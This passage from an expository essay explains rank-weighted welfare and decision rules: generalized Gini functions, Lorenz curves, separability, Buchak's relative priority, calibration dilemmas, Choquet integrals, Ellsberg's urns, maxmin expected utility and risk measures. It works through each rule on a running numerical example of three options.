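The lowest sum, 34/9, is the generalized Gini value of X. This is always the case because whenever a better-off person has a heavier weight than a worse-off one, swapping their weights lowers the sum by the difference between the weights times the difference between the scores. Repeated swaps end with the heaviest weight on the lowest score, the next heaviest on the next lowest, and so on, and no other assignment can have a smaller sum. This result depends on the weights falling from worst-off to best-off. If they rose instead, assigning them by rank would produce the highest sum.

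This identity implies that the function is *concave*, meaning that averaging two distributions person by person gives a distribution whose value is at least the average of their two values. The proof uses the assignment of weights that gives the averaged distribution its lowest sum. Under that assignment, the sum for the averaged distribution is the average of the sums for the two original distributions, and each of those is at least the lowest sum for its own distribution.

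For example, X and its mirror image (0, 8, 10) are each worth 34/9, but their average, (5, 8, 5), is worth 48/9. Do and Usunier rely on concavity to search for the best policy efficiently, because maximizing a concave function over a set that contains all mixtures of its members is a well-understood problem.

### Lorenz curves

A *generalized Lorenz curve* lists the total utility of the worst-off person, then of the worst-off two, and so on up to the whole population. As Do and Usunier explain, a generalized Gini function is a weighted sum of the points on this curve, where the weight on each point is the drop from one rank weight to the next. For 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the drops are 2/9, 2/9 and, at the end, 1/9:

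| Option | Worst one | Worst two | All three | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 8 | 18 | (0 + 16 + 18)/9 = 3.78 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 13 | (8 + 16 + 13)/9 = 4.11 |
| Z | 3 | 8 | 17 | (6 + 16 + 17)/9 = 4.33 |

Since the drops are never negative, an option whose curve is nowhere lower than another's is at least as good under every generalized Gini function. The distribution (9, 8, 1), which came from X by a transfer, has the curve 1, 9, 18 and ranks above X whenever the weights fall at every step. The curves of X, Y and Z cross, so their ranking depends on how steeply the weights fall.

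An option is *Lorenz-efficient* if no available option has a curve that is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. Do and Usunier prove that maximizing generalized Gini welfare with strictly decreasing weights always selects a Lorenz-efficient policy, and that every Lorenz-efficient policy is optimal for some choice of non-increasing weights. They note that rules that add up a power or logarithm of each person's utility cannot, in general, reach all the efficient policies.

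The result requires that policies can be mixed. Suppose the only options are X, Y and a distribution (1, 6, 7), whose curve is 1, 7, 14. Neither X nor Y dominates it, yet no non-increasing weights would select it over both. If mixing were possible, an even mixture of X and Y would give people 7.5, 6 and 2. The mixture's curve is 2, 8, 15.5, which is higher than that of (1, 6, 7) at every point.

### Whether an unaffected person should matter

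Suppose that a decision affects only Ann and Bob. Either Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 10, or they get 3 each. A third person, Cecil, has the same utility whatever happens. With the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the values are:

| Cecil's utility | Ann 0, Bob 10 | Ann 3, Bob 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40/9 | 34/9 |
| 0 | 10/9 | 12/9 |

So the rule favors Bob's large gain when Cecil is doing well, and equality when Cecil is doing badly. When Cecil has 10, Ann is in the lowest position and Bob is in the middle, so their weights are in the ratio 5:3, and Bob's extra 7 outweighs Ann's loss of 3. When Cecil has 0, Ann moves to the middle and Bob to the top, so the ratio becomes 3:1, and Ann's loss outweighs Bob's gain.

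This violates *strong separability*, which is preferential independence applied to people and requires that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. The mean, the harmonic mean and the soft minimum all satisfy this condition. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known reason for wanting it in his example of a divided world. If Ann and Bob live on one side of an ocean that no one has crossed, and Cecil lives on the other, it is strange that the right way to treat Ann and Bob should depend on how well off Cecil is.

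If Cecil has 5, which puts him between Ann and Bob when they are unequal, the equal distribution scores higher by 29/9 to 25/9, a wider margin than when Cecil has 0. It is hard to think of a moral reason why Ann should have more protection because a stranger is in the middle rather than at the bottom.

A theorem by Deschamps and Gevers, which Sakamoto recounts, explains why economists give up strong separability anyway. It covers rankings that stay the same when we rescale everyone's utility in the same way. If such a ranking is also anonymous, separable and strongly Paretian, and meets a mild equity requirement, it must be either utilitarianism, which ranks by the total, or *leximin*, the version of maximin with tie-breaking. Anyone who wants something in between has to drop one of the conditions. Sakamoto reports that replacing strong separability with the weaker *rank-separability* leads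 to rank weights, given continuity and the transfer axiom. Rank-separability lets us ignore only the positions on which two sorted lists agree, so it does not apply to Cecil, whose position changes between the two rows of the table.

A critic of rank weights can drop the rescaling condition instead, and Sakamoto himself shows that the case for it may be weak. Suppose we judge incomes by applying a curved function to amounts in dollars, and a dollar buys 100 yen. If we switch to yen, we can apply the function to one-hundredth of each amount and every ranking stays the same, so the change of currency gives no reason to reject the curved function. But its defender must then identify a meaningful unit or zero, which is easy for dollars and hard for well-being.

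### Buchak's case for relative position

Because the ordinary Gini function is the mean minus a penalty for gaps, philosophers usually read rank weights as a form of *egalitarianism*, the view that inequality is bad in itself. The main rival is *prioritarianism*, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of what other people have. Prioritarians transform each person's utility with a function that flattens as utility rises, then add the results.

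In *Relative Priority*, Buchak argues that rank weights express neither view. She distinguishes a thing's value from its weight in a whole. For example, a long-jump competition might score each athlete by two-thirds of the best jump plus one-third of the second-best. A jump's weight then depends on the athlete's other jumps, though its length does not, and one can accept this scoring without thinking that variation between jumps is bad in itself. Similarly, she thinks a person's well-being has a value that does not depend on anyone else, while its weight in the overall good depends on that person's relative position. With her example weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, utilities of 100, 200 and 300 are worth 156, and three utilities of 200 are worth 200.

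This shows that the view is coherent, but not that it is true. Elsewhere Buchak derives the weights from attitudes to risk behind a veil of ignorance. In *Relative Priority*, her argument for the view is that a society's goodness has a stronger conceptual link to the lives of its worse-off members than to those of its better-off members. People who already accept rank weights will probably agree, but a utilitarian will think this restates the conclusion. A chain's weakest link determines its strength for a physical reason, and nothing comparable connects a society's goodness to its worst-off member.

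Her argument against prioritarianism is more persuasive. Suppose Ann is the only person in the world and can have either a utility of 200 for certain or a coin toss between 100 and 300. If she maximizes expected utility, she is indifferent, and any small bonus added to the coin toss should make her take it. Now suppose a benevolent stranger chooses for her, and he values utilities of 100, 200 and 300 at 100, 190 and 250. The coin toss is worth 175 to him and the certain outcome 190, so he picks the certain outcome even when a small bonus makes the coin toss better for Ann, and nobody else benefits. Prioritarians can avoid this by applying their function to Ann's expected utility, but they still have to explain why her good and its moral value differ when no one else exists. Rank weights avoid the problem because a person alone has a weight of 1.

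Buchak replies to the divided world by distinguishing what would be better for Ann and Bob from what would be better for the group of three. Cecil is irrelevant to the first question, but it is unsurprising that he affects the second, since he is a member of the group. She admits the drawback that people must decide whose good they are promoting before they can apply the rule, and compares this to conflicts between what is good for a family, a country and humanity. The comparison is imperfect, because those conflicts arise when outsiders gain or lose, and Cecil does neither. Still, the problem is manageable where the group is obvious, as it is for the lanes at a junction.

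One objection to rank weights is that they disregard how badly off people are in absolute terms. Buchak gives the familiar reply that utilities already reflect this. For readers who remain unconvinced, she suggests *hybrid prioritarianism*, which applies rank weights to transformed utilities, as a quasi-OWA operator does. Sakamoto derives rules of the same form from his revised axioms.

### Calibration dilemmas

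Prioritarians and defenders of rank weights both want to give moderate priority to the worse-off. In *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, Nebel and Stefánsson (2021) argue that moderation about small differences commits both groups to extreme positions about large ones. They adapt an argument that the economist Matthew Rabin made about risk.

Suppose that two people have the same utility and that, whatever level they start from, we would reject a change that lowers one person's utility by 0.5 and raises the other's by 1. For a prioritarian, the unit from 101 to 102 must then be worth less than the half-unit from 100.5 to 101. That half-unit is worth at most half as much as the unit from 100 to 101, because value per unit never rises as utility increases. So each unit is worth less than half the one before it, and all possible gains above 100 together are worth less than twice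 the half-unit just below 100. Even if we reject only changes that lower one person's utility by 0.9 and raise the other's by 1, Nebel and Stefánsson show that a loss of 8 for half the population must outweigh a gain of any size for the other half.

Limiting the preference to low levels of utility helps less than one might expect. A prioritarian who would reject a loss of 0.75 in exchange for a gain of 1 at every utility level up to 100 must prefer a population where everyone has 75 to one where half have 55 and half have 1.67 million.

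Rank weights avoid this particular result. With two people, rejecting a loss of 0.5 for a gain of 1 implies only that the lower position has more than twice the weight of the higher. We would then also reject a loss of 50 for a gain of 100, which seems reasonable.

Rank weights can imply extreme trade-offs in large populations. Suppose we rank 10,000 people by how well off they are. For two neighbors in the ranking, we would rather have them equal than have one lose 0.9 units and the other gain 1, when this affects no one else and changes nobody's position. Then the better-off position must have less than 0.9 times the weight of the position below it. If we have the same preference for every neighboring pair, the weights shrink by at least a tenth at each step up the ranking, and by a factor of at least 6 × 10²²⁸ over 5,000 steps. So we must prefer everyone being equal to half the people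 losing 2 units and the other half gaining 1.23 × 10²²⁹.

Nebel and Stefánsson consider several ways to soften the assumptions, in each case starting from a population of 10,000 equals:

| Where we prefer equality between neighbors | Loss rejected for a gain of 1 | Gain that cannot justify a loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.9 | 1.23 × 10²²⁹ for the better-off half |
| Whole population | 0.99 | 1.33 × 10²² for the better-off half |
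| Worst-off tenth only | 0.9 | 1.14 × 10⁴³ for the other nine-tenths |
| Worst-off tenth only | 0.99 | 509 for the other nine-tenths |

The ordinary Gini weights avoid this problem because they are consecutive odd numbers, which soon become almost equal in ratio. The tenth- and eleventh-best-off people have weights in the ratio 19:21, so from there down, the rule accepts a loss of 0.9 to one person if the next better-off person gains 1. The rule is also moderate in trade-offs between large groups. The better-off half of any even-numbered population has exactly a quarter of the total weight, so a loss of 2 to everyone in the worse-off half is acceptable if everyone in the better-off half gains more than 6.

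Nebel and Stefánsson object that the ordinary Gini function then gives significant weight to inequality between neighbors only at the very top, where it matters least. A defender can answer that two neighbors among 10,000 people have practically the same relative position, so someone who believes in relative priority should weight them almost equally. This seems right, but it makes the failure of separability more conspicuous. If Ann and Bob are alone in the world, with Ann worse off, the Gini weights are 3:1, and Ann should not lose 0.9 so that Bob can gain 1. If we add 9,998 people who are better off than both of them, the ratio becomes 19,999:19,997, and Ann should lose 0.9 so that Bob can gain 1.

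Some egalitarians might replace rank weights with a measure of inequality that depends on the whole distribution. Nebel and Stefánsson test one such rule, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, on four people, two with equal utility and two with 100 more. Under this rule, if we reject a loss of 0.99 to one of the lower pair for a gain of 1 to the other, we must also reject a loss of 1 to two people for a gain of a million to two others when all four start out equal. They have not shown that every rule of this kind fails.

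Utilitarians face a related problem if they oppose inequality of wealth only because money matters less to the rich. Suppose that, at every level of wealth up to $100,000, they would refuse to let one person lose $500 so that another could gain $1,000. They must then prefer two people having $75,000 each to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion.

One reply to the dilemmas is to accept the extreme conclusions. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that someone who can accept them has little reason left to reject leximin as too extreme. They add that the reply fits badly with strong Pareto, which counts an enormous gain to the better-off as an improvement if no one else loses, however much inequality it creates. Another reply is that nobody has reliable intuitions about units of well-being, but this also undermines prioritarian and egalitarian views, whose defenders have no other basis for choosing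 how much priority to give the worse-off. The remaining possibility is to give up the preference for equality in small matters, which leads toward utilitarianism. Nebel and Stefánsson hope that someone will find a better theory but are pessimistic, and they take their results as indirect evidence for utilitarianism.

How serious the dilemma is for rank weights depends heavily on the number of people. If each person's weight is 0.9 times that of the next worse-off person, the worse-off half of a population of ten has 1.7 times the weight of the better-off half, which few people would call extreme. In a population of a hundred, it has 194 times the weight. A designer with a handful of stakeholders can therefore choose weights that fall by a constant proportion, but should not use the same proportion for a system with thousands of users.

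## Choquet integrals and rank-dependent utility: combining ranks with credences

Pure rank weights don't depend on an agent's credences. We can account for both credences and ranks by attaching weights to sets of objectives instead of to single objectives or positions.

A *capacity* is a function v that gives every set of objectives a weight. The empty set has the weight 0, the set of all the objectives has the weight 1, and adding an objective to a set never lowers its weight. A probability is a capacity that is also additive, so that the weight of {A, B} is the weight of A plus the weight of B. Other capacities can make the pair weigh more or less than this sum. One simple way to build a capacity is to square the credence of each set:

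| Set | Credence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| A, C | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

The *Choquet integral* uses a capacity to average an option's scores. It starts with the lowest score, which counts in full because the option scores at least that much under every objective. It then moves up through the remaining scores in order, adding each increase multiplied by the weight of the set of objectives under which the option reaches the new score.

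X's lowest score is 0. A and B both reach 8, so the first rise adds 8 × 0.81 = 6.48. Only A reaches 10, so the second adds 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, and X is worth 7.2. Z is worth 3 + 2 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.09 = 4.98, and Y is worth 4 + 1 × 0.36 = 4.36. For sorted scores s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, the formula is

s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)v(S₂) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)v(Sₙ),

where Sᵢ is the set of objectives in position i or higher.

A set's weight is also the value of an option that scores 1 under every objective in the set and 0 under the rest. Marichal's *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral* makes this part of the definition of a weight. We can therefore find a set's weight by asking the agent what guaranteed score would be as good as that option. The agent in the example would answer 0.81 for an option that scores 1 under A and B but 0 under C.

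Grouping equal scores and multiplying each by the weight of its group can lower an option's value when its scores improve. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, warns that straightforward definitions like this are bound to go wrong. For example, an option that scores 9.9 under all three objectives would be worth 9.9, but raising its scores under A and B to 10 would reduce its value to 10 × 0.81 + 9.9 × 0.01, or about 8.2. With the Choquet integral, the value rises to 9.9 + 0.1 × 0.81, or about 9.98.

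### The family of rules

Weighted means and ordered weighted averages are both Choquet integrals, as Llamazares, in *A new class of functions for integrating weighting means and OWA operators*, explains. If the capacity is additive, the result is a weighted mean. If a set's weight depends only on how many objectives it contains, the result is an ordered weighted average. Squaring the credences gives something else, because {A, C} and {B, C} have the same size but different weights:

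| A set's weight depends on | Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its credence | Expected value | 8.40 | 4.60 | 6.00 |
| Its size (1/9, 4/9, 1) | Ordered weighted average | 3.78 | 4.11 | 4.33 |
| Its credence, squared | Rank-dependent utility | 7.20 | 4.36 | 4.98 |

The second row is the third row with equal credences. If A, B and C each have a credence of 1/3, squaring gives 1/9 to each objective and 4/9 to each pair. The lowest score then gets a weight of 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, the middle one 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 and the highest 1/9. These are the ordinary Gini weights.

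With squaring, the Choquet integral is the average lower score when we draw two hypotheses at random, with replacement and with the credences as probabilities. This is because the probability that both draws reach a given level is the square of the probability that one does. X's lower score is 10 with probability 0.36, 8 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.19, which averages 7.2. In the same way, ordinary Gini welfare is the average utility of the worse-off of two people picked at random. Cubing instead of squaring corresponds to taking the lowest score from three draws, and makes the agent more cautious.

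### Distorted credences

Squaring is an example of a *distortion function*, an increasing function f with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. A capacity of the form f(credence) is a distorted probability, and the Choquet integral based on it is *rank-dependent utility*. The economist John Quiggin developed the theory in 1982 for choices with known probabilities, and Menahem Yaari soon developed a version in which the utility of money is proportional to its amount. Gilboa notes that both are special cases of the capacity model.

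Their theories respond to the complaint, described in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle* (Chew and Wakker 1996), that expected utility puts all of a person's attitude to risk into how she values the outcomes. Under expected utility, someone who chooses a certain $90 over an even chance of $200 must value the second $100 less than the first. Rank-dependent utility allows that she values each dollar equally but gives extra weight to the worse outcome.

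The weight of each objective is f(credence of doing at least as well) minus f(credence of doing strictly better). In X, C gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, B gets 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 and A gets 0.36. In Z, where B has the highest score, the weights are 0.19 for C, 0.72 for A and 0.09 for B. B's credence is 0.3 in both, but its weight is 0.45 when its score is in the middle and 0.09 when it is at the top.

Distorting credences also solves the problem of duplicate states, which equal weights cannot. If the agent splits hypothesis A into two versions that agree on every option, with a credence of 0.3 in each, the set of hypotheses under which X scores at least 8 still has a credence of 0.9. Every other set that matters keeps its credence too, so X is still worth 7.2. An ordered weighted average would treat the two versions as separate objectives and give a different result.

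Torra's weighted ordered weighted average has the same form. The designer supplies two lists of weights, one for the sources and one for the ranks. In the notation of *The connection between distortion risk measures and ordered weighted averaging operators* (Belles-Sampera, Merigó and colleagues, 2012), the rank weights fix the distortion function at 1/n, 2/n and so on, and the designer fills in the rest of the curve. If the rank weights are equal, the curve is a straight line and the result is the weighted mean. If the source weights are equal, the rule uses the curve only at those fixed points, and the result is the ordered weighted average.

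For the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the curve must pass through 1/9 at 1/3 and 4/9 at 2/3. Both the square function and a line with kinks at those two points do this, but they give different values. X is worth 7.20, Z 4.98 and Y 4.36 with the square function, and 7.42, 5.07 and 4.38 with the kinked line. Belles-Sampera and his co-authors call the choice of curve crucial, especially when there are few scores. A designer who has settled both lists of weights may therefore wrongly think the rule is complete.

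Llamazares constructs another family of rules for combining the two lists, which also reduce to the weighted mean or the ordered weighted average when one of the lists is neutral. In his example with scores of 7, 6, 4 and 3, three members of the family give 4.825, 5.05 and 5.275 from the same pair of lists. So requiring a rule to match both averages in these special cases does not determine its result in other cases.

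### Overlapping criteria

General capacities can express relations between objectives that no list of weights can. Marichal's example is a school that grades students in statistics, probability and algebra, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Students who are good at statistics are usually good at probability, so a weighted mean rewards much the same ability twice. The school can correct this by giving statistics and probability together a weight below 0.6, the sum of their separate weights. If the pair's weight is 0.4, a student with marks of 18, 18 and 10 gets 10 + 8 × 0.4 = 13.2, compared with a weighted mean of 14.8. If few students do well in both of two subjects, such as law and algebra, the school can instead give the pair more than the sum of their separate weights.

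His second example has four students, marked out of 20:

| Subject | Student a | Student b | Student c | Student d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 19 | 19 | 11 | 11 |
| Probability | 15 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Algebra | 18 | 15 | 18 | 15 |

When a student is good at statistics, the examiner cares more about algebra than probability, so she ranks a above b. When a student is weak at statistics, she cares more about probability, so she ranks d above c. No weighted mean can produce both rankings, because a and b differ in exactly the same way as c and d. A Choquet integral can produce both, because a capacity can give statistics and algebra together more weight than statistics and probability together, which puts a above b, and also give probability alone more weight than algebra alone, which puts d above c.

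This flexibility requires the designer to choose a weight for every set of objectives except the empty set and the full set, whose weights are fixed. That means choosing 2ⁿ − 2 numbers, which is 6 for three objectives, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Few people could justify even 50 of them. The designer can reduce the number by allowing interactions between pairs but not among larger groups, which leaves 55 coefficients for ten objectives. The squared credences have this form, since (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1)² expands into squares and products of pairs.

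A capacity also does not make scores comparable. Marichal imagines a student who is excellent at two subjects and gets 20 from one examiner and 18 from another, who never gives more than 18. The order of these marks reflects the examiners' scales, not a difference in the student's ability. He cites a theorem for the case where each criterion has its own zero and unit, which can be changed independently. If the overall score must remain meaningful under such changes, and must equal the individual scores when they are all the same, the only possible rules copy one criterion and ignore the others. Choquet integrals avoid this result only because they assume a common scale.

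### Comonotonic independence

We can combine credences and ranks in many ways, so we need a reason to choose the Choquet integral. The best-known reason is an axiom about choice under uncertainty, a weaker form of the independence axiom that Schmeidler (1989) introduced in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*.

The independence axiom, a central assumption of expected utility theory, requires that if f is better than g, then a coin toss between f and some third option h is better than a coin toss between g and h. When the scores are utilities, a fair coin toss between two options is worth the average of their scores in each state of the world.

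The usual objection is that a mixture can provide a hedge. *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity* (Wakker, 1990) gives an example with two states. One option scores 17 in the first state and 13 in the second, and another scores 1 and 7. An even mixture scores 9 and 10, so it is much less uncertain than either option, because each does relatively well in the state where the other does relatively badly.

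Suppose that two states are equally likely and the agent squares probabilities, so the difference between the better and worse outcomes gets a weight of 1/4. The option (17, 13) is worth 13 + 4/4 = 14, and (1, 7) is worth 1 + 6/4 = 2.5. These values average 8.25, but an equal mixture of the two options, (9, 10), is worth 9.25. This extra value can reverse a preference. The agent prefers a certain 2.6 to (1, 7). But mixing the certain 2.6 equally with (17, 13) gives (9.8, 7.8), which is worth 8.3, so the agent prefers the mixture that contains (1, 7).

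If we reverse the second option's scores to (7, 1), mixing the options no longer provides a hedge. The second option is still worth 2.5, but the even mixture is now (12, 7), which is worth 7 + 5/4 = 8.25, the average of the two options' values. Both options now score higher in the first state, so they are *comonotonic*, meaning that they never put two states, or two objectives, in opposite orders. X and Y are comonotonic because both score highest under A, and Y's tie between B and C is compatible with either order. X and Z are not, because X scores higher under A than under B and Z does the reverse.

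Schmeidler's axiom, *comonotonic independence*, requires independence only when f, g and h are all comonotonic with one another. He proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy this axiom and are complete, transitive, continuous and monotone chooses as if maximizing the Choquet integral of utility with respect to a capacity. The capacity is unique as long as the agent isn't indifferent between everything.

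Chew and Wakker make the same change to the sure-thing principle. Their version allows us to replace a result that two options share without affecting the choice, but only if all four options, the original two and the two altered ones, are comonotonic. This explains why the choice between Y and Z reversed under rank weights when we lowered their shared score under A from 5 to 4. Y scores higher under A than B, and Z scores higher under B than A, so they aren't comonotonic and the restricted principle doesn't apply to them.

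Chew and Wakker show that all rank-dependent theories share this principle. On its own, it allows a wider class of rules, in which the relative weights of sets can change with the level of the scores. Someone who wants the worst-off position to count for more when its occupant is starving could therefore keep the principle and give up the Choquet integral.

Schmeidler also interprets his axiom as a condition on social welfare. If the objectives are people, comonotonic options put them in the same order from worst-off to best-off. Weymark's weak independence of income source is also restricted to comonotonic options. If we add anonymity, a set's weight can depend only on how many people it contains, and the Choquet integral becomes an ordered weighted average.

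Averaging X with its mirror image gives (5, 8, 5), which is worth more than either under the Gini weights. A society gains greater equality, while an agent becomes less exposed to one hypothesis being true. The same axiom permits valuing the average for either benefit, but someone who has a reason to want equality does not necessarily have a reason to hedge.

### Ellsberg's urns

The strongest evidence that describing people's choices requires something like a capacity comes from Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961. In Gilboa's version, two urns each hold 100 balls. The first has 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also has only red and black balls, but you aren't told how many of each. You choose an urn and a color, then draw a ball from that urn and win $10 if it is the color you chose. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but they prefer the first urn.

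No probability fits these choices. If you prefer the first urn whichever color you bet on, each color in the second must have a probability below 1/2, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. A capacity can give each color in the second urn a weight of 0.4 and the pair a weight of 1.

Ellsberg's other experiment has one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Barnett and Ding, in *Expected Utility Maximization under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, work through it with a capacity that gives red 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, red with either of the others 1/2, and black with yellow 2/3. Each bet pays $100:

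| Bet pays on | Value with the capacity | Lowest expected value over all possible proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 16.7 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Both columns match the typical choices of red over black, and of black or yellow over red or yellow. These choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in also paying on yellow. They don't violate the comonotonic version, because the bets on red and on black put those two colors in opposite orders. Gilboa explains the choices by saying that an event's weight can depend on which other events are better or worse. Yellow makes up for the missing information about black only when both win.

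In the hypothesis reading, black and yellow could be two rival value hypotheses. An agent might have good evidence for a 2/3 probability that one or the other is true, but no evidence about which. A general capacity can represent this, but a distorted probability can't, because it requires a credence for each hypothesis to distort.

### Convex capacities and sets of credences

A capacity is *convex* if every objective adds at least as much weight to a larger set as to any smaller set inside it. In the squared example, B adds 0.09 to the empty set, 0.15 to {C}, 0.45 to {A} and 0.51 to {A, C}. Equivalently, v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all sets S and T. Any distortion function whose slope never decreases produces a convex capacity.

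Wakker shows that convexity of the capacity corresponds to pessimism. Suppose f is better than g, and g and h are comonotonic. Mixing g with h provides no hedge, while mixing f with h may provide one, so a pessimist should still prefer the mixture with f. Wakker proves that an agent who maximizes a Choquet integral always has this preference if and only if the capacity is convex. An optimist, who expects uncertainty to turn out well, would dislike the hedge.

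Convex capacities can also be interpreted using probabilities. The *core* of a capacity consists of every list of credences that gives each set at least as much probability as the capacity does. For the squared credences, C must have at least 0.01, and it can have at most 0.19 because A and B together need at least 0.81. Similarly, A can have between 0.36 and 0.84, and B between 0.09 and 0.51. Any credences within these limits that add up to 1 are in the core.

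Schmeidler proved in *Integral representation without additivity* (1986) that, when the capacity is convex, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value over the core. We can find the lowest value by checking the core's corners, and there is one for each order in which the scores could come:

| Order of scores, worst first | A | B | C | Expected value of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 7.20 |
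| B, C, A | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 7.68 |
| C, A, B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 7.92 |
| B, A, C | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 8.88 |
| A, C, B | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 9.12 |
| A, B, C | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 9.60 |

The worst credences for X are (0.36, 0.45, 0.19), which give it 7.2. For Z they are (0.72, 0.09, 0.19), which give it 4.98. This generalizes the earlier result that Gini welfare is the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to people. In that result, every assignment used the same three numbers because all the people had equal standing.

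The six lists average to exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An objective's average weight over all the orders is its *Shapley value*, a game-theory measure that Marichal recommends for judging a criterion's overall importance. So squaring keeps each hypothesis's overall importance equal to its credence, and its only effect is to give a hypothesis more weight when its score is low and less when its score is high.

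If the capacity expresses caution, the designer has to ask how cautious the agent should be. If the core expresses doubt about the credences, the designer has to ask whether the agent's evidence leaves room for a credence of 0.19 in C. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, but evidence could settle only the second question.

### Maxmin expected utility

One can also start with the set of credences, without a capacity. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, consider an agent who has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, and so keeps a set of them and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. This rule is ordinary expected utility maximization if the set contains a single distribution, and maximin if it contains every possible distribution. The last column of the Ellsberg table applies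 the rule to every possible proportion of black and yellow balls.

Barnett and Ding describe an agent that follows this rule as extremely averse to uncertainty, but how averse the agent is depends on the set. If the agent in Ellsberg's experiment is sure that at least 1/6 of all the balls are black and at least 1/6 are yellow, the lowest expected values equal the values with the capacity.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from two distinctive axioms. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. *Certainty independence* requires that mixing two options with the same constant option not change which is better. Certainty independence is weaker than comonotonic independence because a constant option is comonotonic with every other option. They also think it is easier to accept, because people can more easily picture a mixture with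 a constant.

The Choquet integral and the maxmin rule agree when the capacity is convex and the set of credences is its core. Otherwise they can differ. An agent whose capacity isn't convex may welcome some kinds of uncertainty, which an agent following the maxmin rule never does. The maxmin rule can also use sets of credences that are not the core of any capacity.

Suppose an agent consults two advisers about its objective. One has the credences (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other (0.25, 0.4, 0.35), and the agent considers both lists and every mixture of them. The lowest expected values are 5.7 for X and 5.9 for Z, both from the second adviser, so the agent chooses Z. Now suppose the agent instead summarizes the advice in a capacity that gives each set the lower of its two probabilities. A gets 0.25, B gets 0.3, and A and B together get 0.65. The Choquet integral is still 5.7 for X, but it falls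 to 3 + 2 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.3 = 5.5 for Z, so the agent chooses X.

The capacity in this example is convex, but its core is larger than the original set. The core includes (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), which combines the first adviser's low credence in B with the second adviser's high credence in C. No mixture of their opinions gives that result. A capacity records only the lowest probability of each set, not which probabilities go together. If the agent knows this, the maxmin rule makes better use of the evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that a capacity constructed this way may not be convex.

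### Risk measures and neo-additive capacities

Insurers and banks use distorted probabilities to summarize how bad their losses could be. Belles-Sampera and co-authors show that these *distortion risk measures* are Choquet integrals, as are the ordered weighted average and Torra's rule. The measures are defined for losses, where high numbers are bad, so applying them to scores requires flipping the distortion functions.

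CVaR, which they call tail value at risk, is the most useful case here. For the worst share t of the probability, its distortion function for scores is 0 up to 1 − t and then rises in a straight line to 1:

f(p) = 0 if p ≤ 1 − t, and f(p) = (p − 1 + t)/t if p > 1 − t.

With t = 0.4, a credence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and a credence of 0.6 or less becomes 0. X is then worth 8 × 0.75 = 6, Z is worth 3 + 2 × 0.75 = 4.5, and Y is worth 4. Calculating X's value directly also gives 6. The worst 0.4 of the probability for X consists of C's 0.1, with a score of 0, and B's 0.3, with a score of 8, so the average score is (0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 8)/0.4 = 6.

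The function's slope never decreases, so CVaR is the lowest expected value over a core. The core contains every list of credences in which none exceeds 1/t times its original value. When t is 0.4, for example, C's credence can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.25. X has the highest CVaR when t is above 0.2, and Y has the highest when t is below 0.2. At exactly 0.2 all three options tie at 4, so Z is never the sole best option.

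*Value at risk* is the score at the boundary of the worst share, rather than the average inside it. This makes it simpler but more dangerous. With a share of 0.2, X gets 8, because its score of 0 under C has a probability of only 0.1, too little to reach the boundary, and X would still get 8 if that score were minus a million.

A *neo-additive capacity* leaves the agent's credences mostly alone but gives a fixed extra weight to the best and worst outcomes. The name is short for "non-extreme-outcome additive". An option is worth

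γ × (worst score) + (1 − γ − δ) × (expected score) + δ × (best score),

where γ measures pessimism and δ measures optimism. If the two add up to 1, the rule is Hurwicz's. If δ is 0, the capacity is convex, and its core contains every list that takes a share 1 − γ from the agent's own credences and the remaining share γ from any credences at all.

With δ = 0, X wins when γ is below about 0.44, Z wins from there to about 0.58, and Y wins above that. At γ = 0.5, Z is worth 4.5, Y 4.3 and X 4.2. Of the rules that use the credences, this is the first to choose the option that does reasonably well under every hypothesis. It also needs only two parameters however many hypotheses there are, so it is much easier to explain than a full capacity.

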